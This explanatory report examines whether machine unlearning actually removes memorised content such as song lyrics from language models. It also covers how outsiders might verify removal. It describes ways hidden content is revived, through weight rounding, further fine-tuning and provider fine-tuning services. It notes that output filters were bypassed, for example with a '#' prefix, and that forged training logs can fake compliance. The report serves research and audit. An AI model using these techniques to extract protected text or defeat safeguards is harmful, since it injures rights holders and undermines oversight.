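People who run a model on limited hardware often compress it by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. With 4 bits, the allowed values are 25 apart, so a weight of 40 becomes 50. If unlearning had changed that weight from 40 to 43, it would still become 50, so rounding would undo the change. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 1.6 apart, so 40 and 43 stay distinct.

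Unlearning methods keep their changes to a model's weights small to protect its other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to those changes when the weights are rounded, using the Harry Potter and BBC models from the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they had 83% of it.

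| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on drift | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with a limit on drift | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding a model's weights adds no knowledge of the books, and the model retrained without them didn't start reciting them after rounding. This is strong evidence that unlearning hid the content rather than removing it. Gradient difference did best on copying, but after rounding, its score on questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7, nearly as high as the rounded original model's. A novelist who objects only to copying might accept that result.

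As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. With NPO and a retain term, this kept the copying score at zero after compression, but the score on the fan wiki fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference instead, the model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge fell almost to zero. The results depended heavily on the settings.

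Newer methods vary widely in how well their unlearning survives compression. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), SimNPO's copying score for Harry Potter rose from 0 to 71 after 4-bit compression, while the score for the paper's own method stayed below 1 and RMU's did not rise. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and puts the whole change into small added matrices, called adapters, so that the change is large enough to survive rounding.

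### Training on something else

Unlearned text can also come back when someone trains the model further on different text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. They then briefly trained the model on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt. Given the first 40 words of each of 15 passages, the model produced continuations much closer to the book than it had after unlearning, some of them word for word.

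A similar test used questions about biological and computer security, and an AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent, then 6.2 after further training on public text that contained none of the answers.

A toy experiment suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues made a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, and then unlearn them. Further training on text that stopped at "Anthony" also brought back "Mark". With enough of this training, the pair returned every time if it had appeared seven times in the lists, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them, and a lyric with a repeated chorus has many such links.

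Two of their side results matter for choosing a method. Unlearning done through adapters was especially easy to reverse, so using adapters to solve the compression problem may make this one worse. RMU held up better on text. Further training restored its answers to multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences again. However, RMU is also the method most likely to have trouble with a lyric's everyday words.

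It is still unclear which further training is likely to revive unlearned content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training on text with a similar sentence structure revives it more than training on text about the same topic, and that varying the sentence structure of the forget set makes the unlearning last longer. If that holds for songs, training on other rhyming verses could do more to revive a lyric than training on articles about it.

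### Some facts in, other facts out

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out the possibility that further training teaches the model the answers again. They collected facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth.

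On facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the model retrained after unlearning reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, including gradient difference and RMU. The percentage somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing among four answers gets 25% right. If the original model scored 65%, for example, 88% of that is about 57%, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing to full recovery.

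The result was different for invented people's birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added to the model through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. For two of the three methods, the same ratio was under 35%, which may be little better than guessing. So unlearning might work on material that a model learned recently and superficially. This raises doubts about benchmarks such as MUSE, which add their material in the same way.

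The experiment can show that a fact was hidden, but not that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the rest. But when Deeb and Roger designed a model to hide individual birthdays while still giving others, retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. They warn that this result may not carry over to more natural cases.

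### Books that came back

The evidence closest to a real copyright request concerns ordinary safeguards rather than unlearning. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing task that used only Haruki Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced passages from books by more than 30 other authors, including single runs of more than 460 words, long enough to contain a 300-word lyric. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced a run longer than 26 words.

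Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories brought back almost no long passages. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on text the models had probably seen in their original training reactivates what they memorised during that training.

Their largest figure, up to 85–90% of a book, counts every matching run of at least five words across 100 attempts per passage. For books by authors other than Murakami, about 49% of the words on average were in such runs, but only about 3% were in runs of 50 words or more. The share in these longer runs was much higher for some books, such as *Coraline*, where it was 69% for GPT-4o.

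Liu and colleagues also compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with a version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The pretrained model reproduced books readily. The instruction-trained version barely reproduced them until fine-tuning brought most of the text back, so Meta's further training had evidently hidden the books rather than removed them. They didn't test whether a dedicated unlearning method would have done better.

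### Text that the user supplies

Pasting an unlearned lyric into the prompt can also make the model reproduce it, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". This happens even after perfect removal, so it isn't evidence that the lyric was only hidden.

They argued the point without experiments, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later tested it on models trained without text related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The models did well with the passage. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal signals on a chosen subject much as RMU does, stopped them from using it.

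Shumailov and colleagues leave open who is responsible for an output that the prompt made possible. The user seems responsible if they pasted the lyric into the prompt, and the provider seems responsible if its own search tool fetched it.

### Making the change last

Some researchers reply that unlearning fails these tests because nobody designed it to pass them. One explanation, described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that ordinary NPO makes the unwanted text improbable, but a small change to the weights in the wrong direction makes it probable again. Sharpness-aware methods repeatedly look for the worst such change during training and make the text improbable there too. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the compression failure to the same kind of fragility.

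*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation, that most methods mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal signals, which later training easily restores. Its method therefore alters weaker patterns as well.

How robust an unlearning method looks depends on the test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a model can seem safe after further training on retained material, but return most of the forgotten content when the training data also includes forgotten material. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed unlearning that survives tampering as an unsolved problem and described the methods' difficulties as persistent.

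### Copying the answers into a new model

A more promising response is to abandon the old weights through distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show that outputs reveal little about weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs nearly matched on both Korean and English text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

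A provider could meet the usual standard of success by matching the retrained reference model's answers almost perfectly and still have the lyric in its model's weights.

A student that started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The benefit was similar when the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning, but smaller when that unlearning had gone badly.

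Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the amount of noise and α sets how much of the old model to give up. More damage made the unlearning last longer but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining and took 60–80% of the computing. For a model that costs $300 million to retrain, that would be $180–240 million, which is hardly a cheap answer to one songwriter. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, and unlearning the lyric first would add little to that bill.

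The method worked less well on a more realistic model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of text they used for the repair, about 0.015% the size of the original training data.

Distillation is attractive for removing a lyric mainly because the provider needs only a sample of the unwanted material to start with, and doesn't have to find every fan page. But if the teacher can still recite a live version of the song after the first step, the student may learn that version from it. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that distillation reduces memorisation of training text, but *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that a teacher's full list of probabilities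 can leak memorised data that the student never saw. Distillation is also not removal in the strict sense, because the student inherits whatever general skill the teacher gained from the song.

### Leaving the material out from the start

Instead of removing material after training, O'Brien and colleagues tested keeping it out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all their data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents. A gentler version used a second AI model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

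The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it soon undid circuit breaking. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips.

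Their result is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights in the same models, which left every output unchanged but altered how quickly further training took effect. After the same amount of training on the missing subject, the rescaled filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling. They conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against tampering.

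That conclusion seems a bit too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, still behind the unfiltered model's 60.0%, though the results varied between runs. The comparison also boosts only the filtered model. But Rosati and colleagues show that relearning speed is an unreliable test. They also slowed the unfiltered model until it learned more slowly than the filtered one, so a provider could in principle make a model appear to have lost content it still contains. A test like Deeb and Roger's, which checks for facts that the retraining didn't supply, is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

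*DETER* (November 2026) filters the data and also suppresses a subject during the original training. This more than doubled the models' resistance to further training on the subject, compared with filtering alone or RMU. It is not yet known whether that advantage would hold under Rosati and colleagues' rescaling.

It matters to the songwriter whether the provider's own training left the lyric in the model, and a model that never saw the words can't have memorised them. How fast someone could teach the lyric to a model again hardly matters, because anyone who trains a model on the lyric already has the words.

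### From weapons to lyrics and faces

Most of these experiments test knowledge related to weapons, or invented facts, so their percentages don't apply directly to song lyrics. A model can answer a multiple-choice question from partial memory, but it needs every word to recite a song. Suppose compression restores a lyric well enough that the model picks the right next token 98% of the time. The model would then get 50 tokens in a row right about 36% of the time, but a full 400-token lyric only about 3 times in 10,000. A test that looked only for the complete song would miss much of the copying.

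In other respects the evidence probably understates the problem. A model learns a popular lyric during its original training, so the lyric resembles the facts that came back in Deeb and Roger's experiment more than the birthdays that didn't. Recovering a long passage is also better proof of hiding than recovering an answer about biology, because a model might work out the answer from general science but couldn't work out an arbitrary detail such as the color of a coat.

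There is less evidence on faces. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on models that sort pictures into categories. For most methods, they could restore much of what the model had supposedly lost, because its internal signals still distinguished the category even though its answers no longer did. The result is only suggestive for image generators, since these models label pictures rather than draw them. However, generators can also still draw an erased character from an indirect description. If a user uploads a photograph of someone, the generator may be able to copy the face from it, whatever its weights contain.

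### When hiding is enough

If a model runs only on the provider's computers, users can't round its weights or retrain it. Hiding the lyric and using an output filter to catch leaks may then give the songwriter most of what a takedown is meant to provide, though it wouldn't satisfy the Munich judges.

A provider that hosts its own model may still bring the lyric back by accident when it compresses the model to save money, so it should test the version it serves. Some providers also let customers fine-tune their models, and Liu and colleagues used these services to get their results from GPT-4o and Gemini. Google's output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, which suggests that a provider should keep its filters running on customers' versions too.

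When a model's weights are published, hidden content can resurface by accident. Someone who compresses the model to fit a home computer may restore the lyric without knowing that anyone asked for its removal. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore test compressed copies first. Publishing also gives it a much stronger reason to use distillation or to leave the lyric out of the training data.

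## Can an outsider check that a provider complied?

Compressing a model or training it further can bring back a hidden lyric, but running these tests requires access to the weights. The songwriter usually has only a chat window and the provider's emailed promise that the lyric is gone. How much the songwriter can find out depends on what the provider claims to have done and who holds the evidence.

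### Testing a filter by asking

The evidence for an output filter is the system's answers, so anyone with an account can collect it. Suppose a tester asks for blocked lyrics 3,000 times, choosing wordings at random from the ways real users ask, and never gets one. If the filter missed a fraction f of such requests, the chance of 3,000 clean answers would be

(1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5% when f is 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most about one request in a thousand. But if the service gets ten million such requests a day, that still allows 10,000 leaks a day. To bring the limit down to one leak a day, the tester would need about 30 million clean answers, which would take nearly a year at one request a second.

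The calculation also assumes that users will ask in the same ways as the tester. Sending one prompt 3,000 times to a system that always picks the top-ranked token amounts to a single test. Random prompts also reveal little about people who set out to beat the filter. Testing a random sample of ordinary requests would probably never have revealed the trick of starting each line with "#", which got past GitHub Copilot's filter.

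A provider can weaken or switch off the filter after the test. It could also recognise the tester's account and filter it more strictly, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Testers can reduce both risks by using ordinary accounts and repeating the test without warning.

A leak can also mislead, because a chatbot that can search the web may have copied the lyric from a fan page. In that case, the leak doesn't show whether the provider changed the weights. The tester should turn search off where the service allows it, and keep the lyric out of the prompt.

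### Measuring how likely a lyric is to come out

If a provider says it has fine-tuned, edited or unlearned, a tester can try to measure the extraction probability, the chance p that one attempt produces the passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use the fact that the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

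1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, this is 63%. A tester who tries once and gets nothing has therefore learned very little.

Developers commonly test for memorisation by generating text once, always picking the top-ranked token. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the model Pythia 12B received the first 50 tokens of a passage and got the next 36 right, then went wrong because the correct token ranked second. The usual test would count that passage as not extractable. But when the model sampled at random from the 40 most likely tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation on each attempt, or about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Sampling can also miss text that the usual test would find, such as a lyric whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, so a careful tester tries both methods.

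Someone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p, the probability that one attempt produces the lyric, without repeated attempts. They run the lyric through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 real attempts on each of 250 passages, and the results matched. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* uses the same calculation for whole books.

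The model's token probabilities can also reveal memorized text that no practical number of attempts would produce. For example, the model might give every correct token of a lyric a 90% chance, which would be very unlikely for a song it had never seen. Chat windows don't show these probabilities, so the provider of a closed model has to supply them.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't say how low p should be, because a stock phrase and a credit card number call for different limits. A regulator using the measure would have to set those limits itself.

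### Guessing what a model trained on

A low extraction probability shows that the model is now unlikely to output the lyric, but the lyric may still influence the model. Researchers often look for remaining influence with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar texts from outside the training data. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random outside one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

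Membership inference tests are weak on language models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models to calibrate one of the best methods. Under typical training conditions, its score stayed below 0.7, and it was only 0.553 on their largest model, which had about a billion parameters. They also found no correlation between the test's success on a text and whether the model would reproduce it, so a result suggesting that a song lyric wasn't in the training data doesn't show that the model won't reproduce the lyric.

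Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training and added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They then compared the result with the institute's own model, whose training in that stage was otherwise identical.

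Even with a better comparison than any real tester would have, the test caught only 3.8% of documents that appeared once in the training data, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of documents that weren't in it. Suppose people ask about 1,000 documents, of which 100 appeared once in the training data and the rest did not appear. The test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine, so most of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data.

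A hit song is easier to detect because it appears on many pages. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into training data several times, the test began to catch most of them between four and eight copies. A music publisher can also combine evidence from its whole catalogue. With a close comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only an earlier published version of the model for comparison, the same result took 87 pairs. Each pair needs a similar work known to be absent from the training data, which is hard to establish when the provider keeps the data secret.

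Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to using membership inference tests as proof. To convince a court, an owner must show how often the test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the work. For a large commercial model, that would require training another one without the work. Comparing the work with newer ones doesn't solve the problem, because the test may only detect changes in style. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that such differences explain much of the tests' apparent success on large models, though the tests work much better on material added by fine-tuning.

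### When a good score means nothing

Developers often treat a membership score near 0.5 after unlearning as a success. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested that assumption by fine-tuning two small models, then repeating the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. The second version of each model is a retrained reference model, at least for the fine-tuning stage, so its score should be near 0.5.

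On a set of book passages, the reference scores were as low as 0.122, so an honest provider that had repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted passages would have failed the test. In one case, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523 when the researchers switched to comparison passages from the same source as the deleted ones.

Where the reference did score near 0.5, Gulati and Wunder required an unlearned model to meet several conditions at once. Its membership score had to be close to 0.5, and it had to remain useful. The predictability of the deleted text had to fall at least half as much as it did after retraining, while that of the kept text barely changed. None of the settings they tried for three unlearning methods, including versions of gradient difference and NPO, met all the conditions. Some badly damaged models would have passed on the membership score alone.

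One proposal is to do a few retraining runs to validate a test, then use that test on many later requests. This could work for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records, but it isn't practical for a lyric learned in a chatbot's main training run. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues more generally that definitions of unlearning based on comparison with a retrained model usually can't be audited.

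### Planting a marker in advance

An owner who plants something distinctive in the data before training can get much better evidence. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested this on models that classify images and text. Some users add a secret pattern, such as a few coloured pixels, to part of their data and give those items a false label. A model trained on these items learns to give the false label when the pattern appears. After requesting deletion, the user submits new items with the pattern and counts how often the model returns the false label.

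With ten possible labels, a model that never saw the pattern would give the false label in about 3 of 30 queries. If a model that kept the data gives it 80% of the time, it would do so in about 24 of 30. A user who treats 12 or more false labels as evidence that the provider kept the data would wrongly accuse an honest provider in fewer than one in 10,000 tests, and would miss a dishonest one even less often. Sommer and colleagues got both error rates below one in a thousand with 30 queries, when 5% of users took part and marked half of their data.

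For text, an owner could write 1,000 nonsense lines, pick one at random and add it to the official lyrics page. A model that never saw the page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published line the highest probability. The owner therefore knows the false alarm rate without training another model, which answers the objection that Zhang and colleagues make to ordinary membership tests.

Text markers of this general kind have worked in experiments. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Longer passages repeated many times gave an AUC of 0.75. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of more than 0.86 for markers that readers wouldn't notice, even after full paraphrasing.

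Adding a marker to a song now doesn't help the owner check for deletion if the song is already in the model. Fan pages may copy the words without the marker, and a developer that strips repeated passages from its training data may remove the marker and keep the song. If the marker can no longer be detected after a deletion request, the owner has good evidence that the model has lost the marker but much weaker evidence that it has lost the lyric.

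### Looking inside the model

An outsider can't tell from a model's outputs whether the data it was supposed to unlearn still influences it, because a provider can change the answers and leave the rest of the model alone. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes image classifiers that were deliberately altered in this way. They passed the usual output tests about 97% of the time, although their internal processing of the deleted data hadn't changed. An honest provider's output filter can have the same effect, since a chat user can't distinguish a filtered lyric from an unlearned one.

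Zhou and colleagues propose running the old and new models side by side and measuring four kinds of change in their internal signals. The new model passes only if at least two of these change clearly more for the deleted items than for similar items that the provider kept. The method's average accuracy was between 95% and 99%, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But the verifier has to receive the real models, and a change in the internal signals doesn't prove that nothing recoverable remains. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also argues for examining the inside of language models, because behavioural checks can miss "shallow unlearning".

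An edit is easier to recognise. ROME changes one matrix in a simple pattern, so anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other and see exactly what the provider changed. This doesn't show that the old answer is gone, but that hardly matters to Nora Feldwick, the accountant whom a chatbot calls a fraudster. She cares about what users read, and she can check that by asking the chatbot about herself in as many wordings as she likes.

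A provider could also offer figures it has calculated itself. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much less probable each text is under the new model than under the old one, then check whether the requested texts stand out from the rest. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, eight of eleven unlearning methods passed this test. None of the eleven passed it while also doing well on all three of forgetting, keeping other knowledge and concealing which data the provider had removed.

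The proposed solution first trains the model to widen the gap where it is too small. It then answers users by drafting text with the original model and rejecting drafts that the comparison flags. This improved the scores, but the system still runs a model trained on the data covered by the removal request. It amounts to a sophisticated output filter, so a songwriter who made such a request shouldn't accept its audit figures as evidence of removal.

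### Checking a training log

Companies have often offered a signed statement as evidence that they destroyed a model, as with Everalbum and Clarifai. A company that lies in one risks penalties, but the statement alone doesn't let an outsider check whether the model was destroyed.

A provider that retrains could keep a log as evidence. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a log that records versions of the model during training, along with the data and settings for each step. A verifier picks some steps, repeats them and checks that each leads to the next recorded version. The verifier has to allow small differences, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result.

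The log doesn't prove removal, even if none of the recorded data contained the lyric. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of texts. Suppose that, for one weight, the lyric gives a change of +3 and another text gives +1, for an average of +2. Two different texts that give +4 and 0 have the same average. A provider could leave the model untouched and record the second pair in the log instead of the first.

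The same weights can result from training with or without a particular item, so inspecting the weights alone can't prove that a provider unlearned it. A plausible training log isn't enough either, because the provider has the true log and needs to alter only the steps that used the item. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can prove only that it followed a certain procedure, and only if outsiders can examine how it did so.

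In a real model, a substitute batch has to produce almost the same change in every weight, which is much harder than matching one number. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged logs with the differences that come from honestly repeating a training step. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a strict enough tolerance would catch them. Better forgeries may still be possible. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that nobody can prove such logs secure without a better theory of how training works.

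The argument also seems weaker for a lyric that a model can recite. A substitute batch would have to push the model towards the same 400 tokens, and probably only another copy of the song could do that. Substitution is more plausible for one holiday photograph among millions, because many others could have much the same effect.

### Providers that pass without unlearning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tested two ways for a dishonest provider to pass verification, again with image classifiers. The one that needs less computation adapts the old log. It passed a log check with a loose tolerance but failed a check that used planted markers. Suliman and colleagues included this kind of forgery in their comparison and found that a stricter tolerance could detect it.

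The second method passed the marker test and a log check that allowed no error. The provider retrains without the deleted pictures, but chooses other pictures to imitate their effect. This took slightly longer than honest retraining. On one set of photographs, its models scored between 82 and 84 out of 100 on the deleted pictures, compared with 84 for honest retraining and 100 for the original model. On these figures, the provider kept very little that was specific to those pictures, so it isn't obvious what it gains.

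A verifier could make this trick harder by requiring the provider to fix a random order for the data before training. A published number already determines the order for OLMo 2, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat part of its training. They also searched all 13 parts of its released training data, 8.3 tebibytes, for matching passages of at least 40 words. A songwriter could search the same data for a lyric. Companies that keep their data secret would have to let a verifier search it.

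Spot checks work better for material that appeared in many training steps. Suppose a song appeared in 500 steps and the provider disguised all of them. A verifier who repeats a random 1% of steps has a 99% chance of including at least one of the 500. For a photograph that appeared in one step, the chance is 1%. Repeating 1% of the training for the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 310,000 GPU-hours, more than it took to train Llama 2 7B, so a verifier could hardly do it for every complaint.

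### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Cryptography may let a provider prove something about a model without handing it over. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one exact set of weights. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm, without seeing those weights, that a calculation with them was correct.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to retraining. The provider retrains without the deleted data and proves that it carried out each step correctly, using a design meant to resist forgery. These proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image network. The stage of OLMo 2's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take more than eight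 months, and a step for a language model would take far longer to prove.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by having the provider prove what score the finished model gives a text. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust them to suit that text. For texts of 512 tokens, the main calculations took up to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in under half a second.

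A 400-token lyric would fit. This could let a songwriter's expert learn the probability a closed model assigns to the lyric, which is far more informative than thousands of chats. But the timings cover the main operations, not a complete audit, and the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights. It also doesn't show that the committed model is the one answering users, which would take a separate proof for each answer.

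Another option is secure hardware, since some processors have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which program ran and on what data. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that uses one to record unlearning. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker. As with a cryptographic proof, doing the calculations correctly doesn't by itself stop the provider from choosing convenient substitute data.

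### Who gets to see what

Most of these checks need more access than a songwriter has.

| Access | Who has it today | What an outsider can test | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any user | Whether particular prompts produce the lyric | A filter, an untested prompt, or a change after the test |
| Token probabilities | Anyone, for published weights; otherwise whoever the provider allows | How likely the lyric is, even if it never appears | A method that hides the lyric well |
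| Weights before and after | Anyone who kept both published versions; otherwise the provider | What changed, and whether compression or further training restores the lyric | Content that no test happened to recover |
| Training data and log | The provider; anyone, for a few fully open models | Whether the lyric was in the data, and whether the steps lead to the released model | A missing copy of the song or a forged log |

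A regulator or a court-appointed expert could examine closed weights and training data under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but that power doesn't give each requester a right to have their own complaint checked.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats enforcement as a series of inspections, each of which costs money and may miss a violation. If one inspection has a 30% chance of catching a provider that hasn't complied, ten independent ones have a 97% chance, at ten times the cost. Ten runs of the same weak test aren't independent inspections, because a test that misses a lyric once will probably miss it every time.

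A copyright owner can sometimes prove to a court that a model contains a work without anyone inspecting the model. In the Suno case, the Munich judges inferred from the outputs that the model had stored the melodies. The same reasoning doesn't help a provider prove that it has removed a work, because a filter could plausibly explain why the work no longer appears in the outputs.

### Ranking the remedies

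It is easiest to check that the output has stopped when a provider publishes the changed weights. Anyone can measure the lyric's probability and try to make the model produce it again, and the result remains valid for that file. An output filter on a hosted model is the next easiest to check, because any user can test it in minutes, although the provider can undo it just as quickly. On a hosted model, fine-tuning, editing, unlearning and retraining are no easier to check than a filter if the tester has only a chat window, because the tester has to use the same queries for all of them and can't tell whether a filter is blocking the lyric.

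Retraining is the best remedy for letting an outsider check that the material's influence is gone, provided that the outsider can search the training data and check a training log whose order the provider couldn't choose. Sharded training reduces the work: with 20 shards, a request about material in one shard requires checking only about 5% of the training.

Unlearning is a distant second because no current test can prove that it worked, although a successful extraction can prove that it failed. Editing and refusal training rank lower because, although the provider can show what it changed, neither method aims to remove the training data's influence. A filter comes last because it doesn't change the weights. A songwriter who is promised removal should therefore ask for evidence about the training, since a chat that doesn't reproduce the song can't show that its influence was removed.

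## What takedown notices show about error and abuse

A removal request can be mistaken or dishonest, and a provider that carries out such a request does harm even if the removal works perfectly. Requests to change AI models are still fairly new, but copyright owners have reported more than 21 billion web addresses to Google Search alone. That record is the best evidence of how often removal requests are mistaken or dishonest, and of who is harmed when a company ignores a valid one.

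### A sample of notices to Google

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) had law students check by hand a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Most of these requests asked Google to remove pages from its search results. Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The rise of the robo notice*, put the sample at 1,800 requests from six months of 2013.

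Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable. In about 4% of requests, the page the sender wanted removed didn't match the work the sender named, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Another 15% didn't make clear which work or which material the sender meant. About 7% raised a question of fair use, and some relied on rights other than copyright or targeted websites that had already shut down.

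Critics fairly object that the sample covers one company's search service and that "questionable" doesn't mean false. A notice that describes a film badly may still point to a pirated copy, and more than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file search sites, where much of the material probably did infringe. Google also helped fund the research, although the researchers state that neither funder saw the results before publication. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because the 30% figure comes from a random sample of 1,800 and should be within about two percentage points of the true share.

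The one-in-25 figure is the safest estimate of the rate of plain error. It probably understates the rate of all wrongful requests, because someone reading a notice can see that a page doesn't match a song but usually can't tell whether the sender owns the song.

A separate sample of requests to Google Image Search looked much worse, with 70% raising serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the sample, and Urban and colleagues judged all of those requests likely to be invalid. About 36% of the remaining requests were also questionable. Most came from individuals and small businesses acting for themselves.

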